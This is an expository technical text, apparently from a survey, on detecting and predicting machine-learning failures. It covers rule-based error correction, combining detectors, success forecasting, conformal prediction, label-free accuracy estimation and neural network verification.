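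Relabelling is easier with only two classes, because if one label is wrong, the other must be right. If Toyota and Dodge were the only options, relabelling the 100 flagged cars would raise the number of right answers from 40 to 60. Consistent with this, Shakarian's keynote *Artificial Metacognition* (2026) reports that rules that included correction improved F1 much more on two-class problems than on problems with several classes.

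### Results with a single model

Xi and colleagues found that rules could detect most of a model's errors but improve its accuracy little or not at all. The rules used the outputs of extra classifiers, each trained to recognise one means of transport, and checked whether speed exceeded the maximum in the training data. On the strongest published model of the time, the rules caught 78% of the errors and 99.6% of their warnings were right, but overall accuracy rose only from 0.747 to 0.760. On another model, the rules caught 98% of the errors, but accuracy stayed at 0.755.

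The rules helped more when conditions changed. After Xi and colleagues left walking and driving out of the training data, the rules improved accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5%, although they could not assign either of the missing labels. Adding 20% of the samples from the missing classes to the data used to learn the rules raised accuracy to about 0.65, an improvement of 17% to 18%, without retraining the models.

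Kricheli and colleagues worked with models that give each image a general label, such as "tank", and a detailed one, such as "T-72". Their method learned from data which labels belong together. A learned rule can, for example, flag an error when the general label is "tank" but the detailed label is a type of artillery. They compared the rules with a neural network trained to predict the same errors, then retrained the image models with a penalty for breaking the learned rules.

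| Images | Error F1, neural detector | Error F1, rules | Accuracy on detailed labels | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 0.802 | 0.832 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 0.690 | 0.778 | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| 36 OpenImage classes | 0.637 | 0.658 | 57.7% | 60.1% |

The rules detected errors better than the neural detector on all three datasets, but the comparison may not be fair. The rules could use the outputs of several additional models, while the neural detector apparently used only the image. Retraining with the learned rules also improved the base model itself, which is useful because a user would not have to run the rules afterwards.

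### Combining models in unfamiliar weather

A detection rule discards some correct answers, but another model may be able to supply them. Testing this requires several models and conditions that none of them was trained on. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides both in MDS-A, a dataset of simulated aerial images of a city. Five of its six training sets each have one weather effect (rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves), and the sixth has none. Each training set comes with its own object detector, and the test sets mix the effects.

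Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, extended this to 15 test sets and combined the six detectors by abduction, which means searching for the explanation that best fits a set of observations. Their method has four steps:

1. Each detector's own rules, learned from its training data, withdraw suspect labels.
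2. A program chooses which detectors to trust for which classes. It might trust the fog detector on vehicles but not on pedestrians.
3. The choice has to keep as many labels as possible while holding conflicts, such as one object labelled both vehicle and pedestrian, below a set limit.
4. If an object still has two labels, the more confident detector decides.

F1 for identifying objects was on average 13.6% higher than with the best single detector, and accuracy was 16.6% higher. These are relative improvements on low scores. F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.21 on the hardest test set and from 0.54 to 0.64 on one of the easier ones. Majority voting did much worse, with an F1 of 0.05 and 0.26 on the same two sets.

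A follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reports results less favourable to abduction. It used newer detectors and tested several kinds of voting. The best kind gave each object the most common label among the detectors that saw it, and its average F1 was 0.636, against 0.632 for abduction. Stricter voting, which required more of the detectors to have seen the object, scored 0.46. Abduction's advantage over voting in the original paper may therefore be due in large part to how that paper counted votes, though the detectors had changed too.

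Abduction performed better than voting in a simulated attack where three of the six detectors gave the same wrong label to an object. When this happened to 90% of objects, abduction's F1 was 0.42 and the best voting method's was 0.35.

The follow-up's main tests are also easier than real use because the researchers used the correct answers to remove every detection that matched no real object before combining the detectors. A car would not have those answers, so a phantom pedestrian would stay in its data. The method also decides which detectors to trust across a whole set of images, and the exact version took 264 to 349 seconds per test set. A faster approximation took 2 to 20 seconds, with similar results on undisturbed images but less resistance to the attack.

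### Repairing answers with logic

The systems above mostly use logic to decide which labels to keep. When a task has its own strict rules, logic can also produce the replacements. One example is NASR (neural attention for symbolic reasoning), the Sudoku system described earlier, in which a solver replaces the entries that a second network marks as wrong. *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (Cornelio et al., 2023) presents it as a compromise between a fast network that can break the rules and exhaustive reasoning that is too slow to use on every input.

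The second network's mistakes have different consequences. If it marks a right entry as wrong, the solver has another square to fill but can usually restore the entry. If it misses a wrong entry, the solver treats that entry as correct and may find no solution, or fill in other squares wrongly to fit it.

Abductive learning, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses logic during training. Suppose a network reads a handwritten sum as "2 + 3 = 6". A program that contains the rules of arithmetic finds that this is impossible and looks for a small change that would make it true. The network then trains on the revised reading. Several changes may work equally well (2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6 or 3 + 3 = 6), so the program needs other evidence to choose between them.

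*Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) describes a method for correcting a network's errors during use. The network outputs an answer and a "reflection vector" that marks the parts likely to be wrong, and a logic program recomputes only those parts. On Sudoku, this was faster than having a solver work through every blank square.

All these systems rely on consistency checks, which can't detect an answer that is consistent but wrong. If the car model calls a Ford "Dodge, US", the make and country agree, so the check finds no error. Conflicts between models can also be rare. Leiva and colleagues' 2026 paper also tested two detectors, one for ordinary images and one for infrared, that almost never gave an object conflicting labels, so abduction had little to resolve. Its F1 score was 0.672, the same as voting and slightly below the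 infrared detector alone at 0.680.

### Written criticism and a stronger model

Few tasks have rules as complete as those of Sudoku. A common alternative for language models is to have a critique model write comments on their output. Shakarian cites Critic-V, which was trained on deliberately damaged versions of GPT-4o's reasoning. Unlike a confidence score, a written comment can identify a specific mistake. But critique usually requires extra model calls, and an earlier system, CRITIC, revises every answer even when nothing seems wrong.

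Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025), in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, use learned rules to decide which answers need revision. In their system, EDCIM, a small model, Phi-3, writes ten sets of equations for each word problem. The rules test for signs of error, such as too many equations, deeply nested expressions or widely differing answers, and a solver checks that the equations have a solution. If any check produces a warning, GPT-4o receives the problem, the equations and a sentence about each warning, such as "Too many variables were used". GPT-4o then writes new equations, and the solver computes the answer.

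The table gives results on 1,000 algebra problems, 10% of which the researchers used to learn the rules.

| Method | Precision of warnings | Recall of warnings | Problems sent to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | – | – | 0% | 75.2% |
| Rules about complexity only | 76.1% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 86.0% |
| All rules | 48.8% | 74.7% | 38.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | – | – | 100% | 91.6% |

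The full set of rules is the earlier example of a system that does well although about half its warnings are false. These false alarms did little damage because GPT-4o usually confirmed answers that were already right. In a related test, 92.5% of the answers that the rules had wrongly flagged were still right after GPT-4o checked them, and it fixed 75.7% of the real errors. The extra false alarms mostly cost money. For every hundred problems, the full set sent 18.5 more to GPT-4o than the narrow set did and produced 1.7 more right answers.

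The rules account for only part of the improvement over Phi-3. A vote among Phi-3's ten answers, ignoring those with no solution, was right 81.9% of the time. Sending a random 38.3% of problems to GPT-4o and keeping the vote for the rest would give an expected accuracy of about 85.6%, so choosing the problems by rule adds roughly two percentage points.

Better detection would still help. With a perfect detector, EDCIM sent 24.8% of problems to GPT-4o and reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 91.6% when it revised every answer. Accuracy was higher because GPT-4o could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

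The written explanations helped modestly. Replacing them with a fixed prompt that contained only a worked example of a correction reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 83.7% in the main configuration. Keeping the explanations but removing the worked example reduced it more, to 81.8%.

### The cost of designing conditions

An algorithm can select good conditions only from the candidates that people give it. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of EDCIM, because an expert has to choose the candidates by hand and may struggle when a task is hard or poorly defined. The researchers also wrote the sentences that explain each warning. However, EDCIM needed only about 100 labelled problems to learn which conditions mattered.

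Handmade conditions may also fail to transfer. For the aerial images, one condition was whether a detected pedestrian was standing on a street, and another was whether an object's size was unusual for its class. The street condition requires a map of the scene, which rescuers arriving at a disaster may not have.

Leiva and colleagues' 2026 paper replaces these conditions with a learned one. For each detector and class, a program groups the detector's internal representations of training objects into three clusters and records the centre of each. It then measures the distance from a new object's representation to each of the detector's 12 centres, three for each of the four classes, and a small classifier converts these distances into a probability of error. The condition is true if this probability passes a threshold.

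The new condition produced final F1 scores within 0.002 of those from the handmade conditions, and it saves a lot of manual work. But it is a learned monitor, with the weaknesses described earlier. Its warnings had an average precision of 0.74 and caught only 19% of the errors. It also gives an engineer less to check, because "the error score is above 0.6" explains less than "the pedestrian is not on a street".

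The two kinds of condition flagged almost entirely different objects. In one test, both flagged 405 detections, the learned condition alone flagged 3,347 and the handmade ones alone flagged 4,921. Using both together did not improve the results and sometimes made them slightly worse, because the extra warnings caused too many correct labels to be withdrawn. Surprisingly, such different warnings led to nearly identical scores, possibly because most of the benefit came from combining six detectors and the rules made little difference.

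## Predicting performance before the answer is known

Learned rules and most other monitors act on an answer that a model has already produced. A forecast can be made earlier, for either a single input or a whole population. For example, it might give the chance that the pedestrian detector will be right about the next image, or the detector's average accuracy on a month of unlabelled images from a new city.

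Identifying individual errors and predicting average accuracy require different qualities in a confidence score. The flat score in the first section gave the average accuracy exactly but could not identify errors, while a score that ranks images well can get the average badly wrong.

### Learning from records of past success

An assessor is a separate model that predicts, from the input alone, how well a base model will do on it. Engineers train it much like the error monitors described earlier, on a record of the base model's successes and failures on labelled questions. It estimates p(V = 1 | i, s), where V is 1 for a success, i is the input and s is the system. If the records cover several systems, s can include features such as their size, so one assessor can make predictions for all of them. Unlike many of those monitors, an assessor does not read the base model's activations, so a company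 can use it before paying to run the base model.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an assessor for agents in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs search for rewards in a virtual arena. The paper scores forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting the overall success rate for every attempt scored 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate instead lowered the score to 0.176, which was most of the total improvement. Adding features of the task lowered it to 0.148, and just three of those features (the reward's size, distance and position) were enough for 0.154.

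### Describing tasks by their demands

An assessor trained on the wording of questions may learn patterns that do not carry over to other tests. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead describe each question by what it demands. They wrote scoring guides for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5.

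The researchers also gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 in logical reasoning and a model's ability on that scale is 2, the model will probably fail, and the gap in logical reasoning may explain why.

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the demand ratings to make the forecasts. A random forest averages the results of many simple decision trees. The researchers compared it with a Llama model trained on the text of the questions. Both had an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks. On tasks missing from the training data, the random forest scored 0.81 and Llama 0.79. When whole benchmarks were missing, the random forest fell to 0.75 and Llama did much worse.

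The fall was largest for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Today's models would presumably get even fewer wrong, so an assessor for them would need to be trained on harder questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version published in Nature, reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the preprint, the AUROCs for those two models were 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of forecasts that were correct. If it is the share of correct forecasts, it should be compared with 71% for GPT-4o, the share that would have been correct if the forecast had always been success.

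### Forecasting the success of agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, forecast whether coding agents will complete a task. They use item response theory, a method from exam design that places ability and difficulty on one scale. If an agent has ability θ and a task has difficulty β, the probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is two points higher succeeds 88% of the time. Researchers normally estimate difficulty from past attempts, which a new task does not have. Ge and colleagues instead predict it from the task's description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. They also split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for its scaffold (the tools and instructions through which it acts), so they can forecast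 how new combinations of the two will perform.

The table gives AUROCs for two coding benchmarks. The last column uses difficulties fitted to the actual results, so it is an upper limit for this method.

| Test | Past success rate only | Predicted difficulty | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, new tasks | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| SWE-bench Pro, whole benchmark new | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
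| GSO, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| GSO, whole benchmark new | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for new tasks was 0.84. But someone giving an agent a new job would not have the reference solution, and probably not the tests. With only the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.79.

These figures may also make the difficulty estimates look better than they are. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. Assigning every task the same difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are much better than others. Assigning each task its benchmark's average raised this to 0.806, even though this cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

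Krsteski and Meyer measured whether predictions ranked tasks correctly by difficulty. Their best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the fitted difficulties, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering. The correlation was 0.23 on benchmarks absent from the predictor's training data. This may be enough for a benchmark designer to make a rough first ordering, but it is weak evidence about any particular task.

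Another problem with using difficulty to judge an attempt in progress is that it doesn't distinguish between attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every attempt the same score.

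In the larger datasets studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between different tasks or different models. Difficulty alone gave an overall AUROC of up to 0.945, but monitors that read the early part of an attempt scored 0.50 to 0.55 when the task and model were held fixed.

An assessor is thus better suited to deciding which tasks to give an agent than which attempts to stop. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed compute budget, allocating compute by task worked better than only stopping unpromising attempts. Early stopping became worthwhile only when the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

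### Declining the inputs most likely to fail

In selective prediction, a system can use an assessor's forecasts to decide which inputs to decline. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, an assessor gives 400 a 99% chance of success, 300 a 95% chance, 200 an 80% chance and 100 a 50% chance, and that its forecasts turn out to be right on average.

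| Lowest chance of success accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 109 | 10.9% | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 59 | 6.6% | 50 |
| 95% | 70% | 19 | 2.7% | 210 |
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 495 |

The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining to answer. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining, and a right answer carries no penalty, the system should answer only when the chance of failure is below 10%. In the example, it would answer 70% of the questions.

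*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes GPT-3 models converting data from one format to another. An assessor rejected tasks to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the right answers, raising accuracy on the remaining tasks from 55.2% to 69.2%. By these figures, the assessor accepted about 79% of the tasks. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125 for the largest model, but getting it required running the model on every task.

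Forecasts can guide these decisions even if they are badly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' probabilities were typically poorly calibrated, but that on many tasks the models were more accurate when their probabilities were more extreme. On those tasks, a user could improve accuracy by discarding predictions with middling probabilities, but would still need labelled examples to know the remaining error rate.

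### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses labelled examples to turn a model's output into a range or set of answers with a guaranteed average error rate. Suppose the car's vision system estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and engineers want a range that misses the true distance only 10% of the time. They could:

1. Collect 99 images with known distances that played no part in training.
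2. Calculate a score for each image, in this case the difference between the estimated and true distances.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 3 metres.
4. Add and subtract 3 metres from each new estimate, so that an estimate of 40 metres becomes a range of 37 to 43 metres.

With n calibration scores and an error target of α, the threshold's position in the order is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

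The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true distance. This holds even if the vision system is inaccurate, but a poor system gets a larger threshold and wider ranges.

For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability it assigns to the right label. The output is then the set of labels whose score is at or below the threshold. The same method can set the alarm threshold of a failure monitor. Engineers collect failure scores from 99 successful attempts and use the 95th smallest as the threshold, so that on average no more than 5% of new successes cause a false alarm.

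The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. With 99 calibration scores and a 10% target, the error rate of a particular threshold varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The error rate can also differ between conditions. If 80% of images are taken in daytime, the ranges could be wrong 5% of the time by day and 30% at night, and still meet the 10% target overall.

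Calibrating separately for night would fix this, but it requires enough labelled night images, and smaller error targets require more of them. A 1% target requires at least 99 scores, and a one-in-a-million target requires at least 999,999. Engineers usually have to search for failures that rare, as the section on stress testing explains.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the order. If the car in the example starts driving only at night, its ranges will be wrong 30% of the time. Some of the robot monitors described earlier similarly raised more false alarms than intended on new tasks. If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can give night images more weight in the calibration, but that does not help if the errors at night have also become larger.

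### Estimating average accuracy without labels

A company that wants to use the detector in a new city could label a random sample of images from that city and count the errors. If it has only unlabelled images, it might estimate accuracy by averaging the detector's confidence, but this estimate is right only if the confidence is still calibrated there on average.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which adjusts for a model's usual overconfidence. If the detector is wrong on 10% of labelled images from the old city, engineers find the confidence threshold that 10% of those images fall below, say 0.72. They then count how many images from the new city fall below 0.72. If 18% do, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The images below the threshold need not be the ones the detector gets wrong, as long as the two totals match. In the researchers' tests, the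 estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Agreement between models can also be used to estimate accuracy. In the same year, Baek and colleagues measured how often many pairs of networks agreed on familiar data and on new data. When accuracy on the new data followed a straight line with accuracy on the familiar data, agreement followed nearly the same line, after a rescaling of the percentages. Engineers can find the agreement line without any labels and then use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose agreement in the new city is 0.8 times agreement in the old city, plus 0.05. A detector that was 90% accurate in the old city would have an estimated accuracy of 77% in the new one.

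Accuracy does not always follow such a line. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, found a line for models that identify animals in photographs and for models that classify land use in satellite images. The relationship was much weaker for models that detect cancer in tissue images from different hospitals. Engineers would need labels from a new hospital to check whether the line held there.

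More recent results for language models are mixed. The average of an assessor's forecasts estimates a model's average accuracy, with an error no larger than the assessor's expected calibration error. For Zhou and colleagues' demand-based assessor, the expected calibration error averaged 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. An estimate within about four percentage points would often be good enough for choosing a model, though the error for a particular model on a particular benchmark could be larger.

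*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that a model's success at predicting some fields in a dataset often did not carry over to another field, which weakens the case for estimating performance from related tasks. For example, a model that predicts survey respondents' incomes well might be poor at predicting how they travel to work. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also comparatively unreliable. Their answers contained useful information about performance on whole tasks, but extracting it often took further processing.

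### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data in every possible case. Suppose the detector reports an empty road for 1,000 night images from a new city, and 100 of them contain a dark shape beside the road. If all the shapes are rubbish bags, the detector is right every time. But exactly the same images could come from another city where the shapes are people sitting on the kerb, and the detector's accuracy there would be 90%.

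An estimator receives the same images, the same outputs and the same labelled data from elsewhere in both cases, so it must give the same estimate. That estimate will be wrong by at least five percentage points in one of the cities. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

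A common assumption is that the mix of inputs may change but the right answer for a given input does not. This rules out two cities with the same images but different right answers. If the detector is right on 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images, and a new route has equal numbers of each, its estimated accuracy there is 82.5%. Even this assumption is not enough if the new route has fog and the labelled data has none, because there is then no data from which to estimate how often the detector is right in fog.

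*Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) uses a different assumption, that the same objects persist across all views of a scene. Its program, MetaGen, receives a detector's reports from several views, without labels or access to the detector's internals.

Suppose a detector reports a cone and a cylinder in the first view, a cone, a cylinder and a sphere in the second, and only a cone in the third. The most likely explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, that the detector missed the cylinder once, and that the sphere was a false alarm. MetaGen therefore raises its estimates of how often the detector misses cylinders and invents spheres. It applies this reasoning to all the scenes together:

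Pr(v, w | o) ∝ Pr(v) × ∏ Pr(oₜ | wₜ, v) Pr(wₜ)

Here v is the set of miss and false-alarm rates, wₜ is the set of objects in scene t, and oₜ is what the detector reported. ∏ means the terms for all the scenes are multiplied together.

Once MetaGen has estimated these rates, it can overrule a majority of views. Suppose a detector reports a sphere in 60% of views that contain none, and misses 5% of real ones. If it reports a sphere in three of five views, a majority vote would accept the sphere. But that pattern is about 16 times as likely if there is no sphere, because the detector would almost always report a real one in at least four of the five views.

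Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors, each with 75 scenes. It identified what was present with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for majority voting. A version that used fixed average rates for every detector scored 80.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from learning each detector's own rates. The advantage was greatest for noisy detectors: at one noise level, MetaGen was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 19.2% for majority voting.

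The researchers also demonstrated MetaGen on the output of a real detector, but their measured results all come from simulations in which errors in different views were independent. In real video, errors are often correlated across views. If a detector misses the same pedestrian in every image, MetaGen cannot use the persistence of objects to detect the mistake.

### Why one measure of reliability cannot replace another

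Corso and colleagues tested whether a result that is easy to measure, such as accuracy on familiar data, indicates how a model will do in other respects. They studied more than 500 vision models for the three tasks described above, measuring accuracy on familiar data, the share of that accuracy that remained after a shift, resistance to deliberate tampering with images, calibration, and the ability to detect inputs unrelated to the task.

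The researchers compared models within groups trained in similar ways, so that the effects of different training methods would not be mistaken for a link between the measures. For most pairs of measures, one accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other. The main exception was that models which kept more of their accuracy after a shift also tended to be better calibrated, on all three tasks.

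Some methods did improve several measures at once. The overall score is an average of the five measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining the outputs of several models raised it by 0.12, and starting from a model already trained on a large general dataset raised it by about 0.08.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, concludes that regulators should not define reliability by a single test. It also warns that improving the measured properties might not change unmeasured ones, including real-world performance. Its summary differs from the paper on one point, the effect of adding altered copies of training images. CSET reports no clear improvement in calibration, whereas Corso and colleagues found that the best models trained this way improved most in calibration.

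### The case for foreseeable failures

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. A system is predictable in this sense if someone can forecast whether it will succeed, even if they cannot forecast what it will do. For example, passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether it will get them home safely, but not every turn it will take.

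The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any available forecaster can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

S is a measure of forecast error such as the Brier score, p̂ is a forecast of success for input i, system s and user u, and v is the outcome. The minimum is taken over all the forecasters that people can build within a given budget, so predictability depends on the available forecasters as well as on the system. In the paper's illustration, six cars each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One tends to fail on winding roads and another in fog, so a simple formula can predict their failures. For two of the others, neither condition helps much in predicting failure.

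A weaker system can be the better choice if its failures can be predicted. Suppose car A fails on 10% of trips, all of them in fog, while car B fails on 5% with no pattern anyone can find. Out of 1,000 trips, car A's owner can cancel the 100 foggy ones and complete the other 900 without a failure. Car B completes 950 trips and fails on 50. Car A is better if a failure is more than twice as bad as a cancelled trip, as a collision clearly would be.

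Among the Animal-AI agents, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict. The paper suggests that someone who values both accuracy and predictability might prefer Juohmaru.

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so the paper recommends weighing predictability against performance, for example by comparing how many inputs a system must reject to reach a given error rate. Simple forecast accuracy can also make a bad system look predictable. In another of the paper's examples, a program sends complaints to one of five departments at random and is right 20% of the time. The paper gives its predictability as 20%, but someone who always forecast failure would be right 80% of the time.

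Making a system simpler does not necessarily make its performance easier to predict either. A program that sends every complaint to the same department is easy to understand, but predicting when it will be right requires working out which complaints belong in that department, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve.

The forecasts also depend on past conditions. Car A's record might show failures only in fog because nobody has driven it in snow. The predictors that Zhou and colleagues and Ge and colleagues built for language models and coding agents became less accurate on new benchmarks. Finally, the argument assumes that the system can decline a task without much loss. Car A's owner can cancel a trip when fog is forecast, but if fog forms halfway through a journey, the car still needs a safe way to stop.

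## Certification: proving that a class of failures cannot occur

Certification can sometimes rule out failures for a whole set of inputs, whereas even a good forecast leaves some chance that a system will fail on a particular input.

### The form of a certificate

The strictest kind of certificate is a proof that

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and P is a property of the output. For the pedestrian detector, X might contain every version of one photograph in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. P might be that the detector reports a person. Researchers call this property local robustness and usually call X a ball around the photograph.

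Testing cannot cover such a set. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take five settings, the image has about 10^2,147 possible versions. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, has to handle all of them together. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X that breaks the property) or no answer within the time limit. Engineers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check.

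### Bounding a network's output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, the brightness of a figure, a, and of the background, b:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 0.6)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the network reports a person when y is above 0.15, a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and b can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

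1. 2a − b is lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, and highest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1. So h₁ is between 0.5 and 1.1.
2. a + b − 0.6 is between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.3.
3. y is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

Since 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.15, the network reports a person for every allowed combination of a and b. With a threshold of 0.25, this would still be true, because y never falls below 0.4, but the calculation could not prove it. The calculated bound of 0.2 is lower than the true minimum because step 3 combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both.

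An extreme case of loose bounds from interval arithmetic is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. If x is between 0 and 1, each term is between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a difference between −1 and 1. In a deep network, each layer's loose bounds become the next layer's inputs, so the error can grow quickly. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says methods like this can produce "severe overapproximations" but work well in practice.

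Better methods, such as CROWN, bound each unit by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the relationship between units. When two units both compute ReLU(x) and x is between 0 and 1, each equals x, so the method finds that their difference is exactly 0. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU bends at zero, so the method encloses it between two lines, such as x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above. It then bounds the difference between −0.5 and 0.5, half the width of the interval result.

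### Splitting the problem

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining looseness by dividing the problem into cases. In the last example, a verifier can treat negative and positive x separately. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the linear bounds give exactly 0. In the tiny network, splitting a at 0.5 gives lower bounds for y of 0.3 and 0.4, which proves the property with a threshold of 0.25. The verifier keeps splitting any case whose bounds are inconclusive.

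A complete verifier will eventually settle every question this way, but it can take an enormous amount of time. Each ReLU unit that might be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

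The value of splitting is clear from an annual contest between verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used linear bounds with branch-and-bound and solved 3,164.

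Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, which makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which ordinary networks are well over 90% accurate. One network trained for verification classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would still classify 66.0% correctly when every pixel value could change by up to 2. For another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

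### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from the original network without analysing the network's internal structure. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer.

If the image changes slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The probabilities of the answers therefore cannot change abruptly, however strangely the original network behaves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for any change smaller than

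R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two positions are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.16, a single value can change from 0 to 1. But if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, each can change by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

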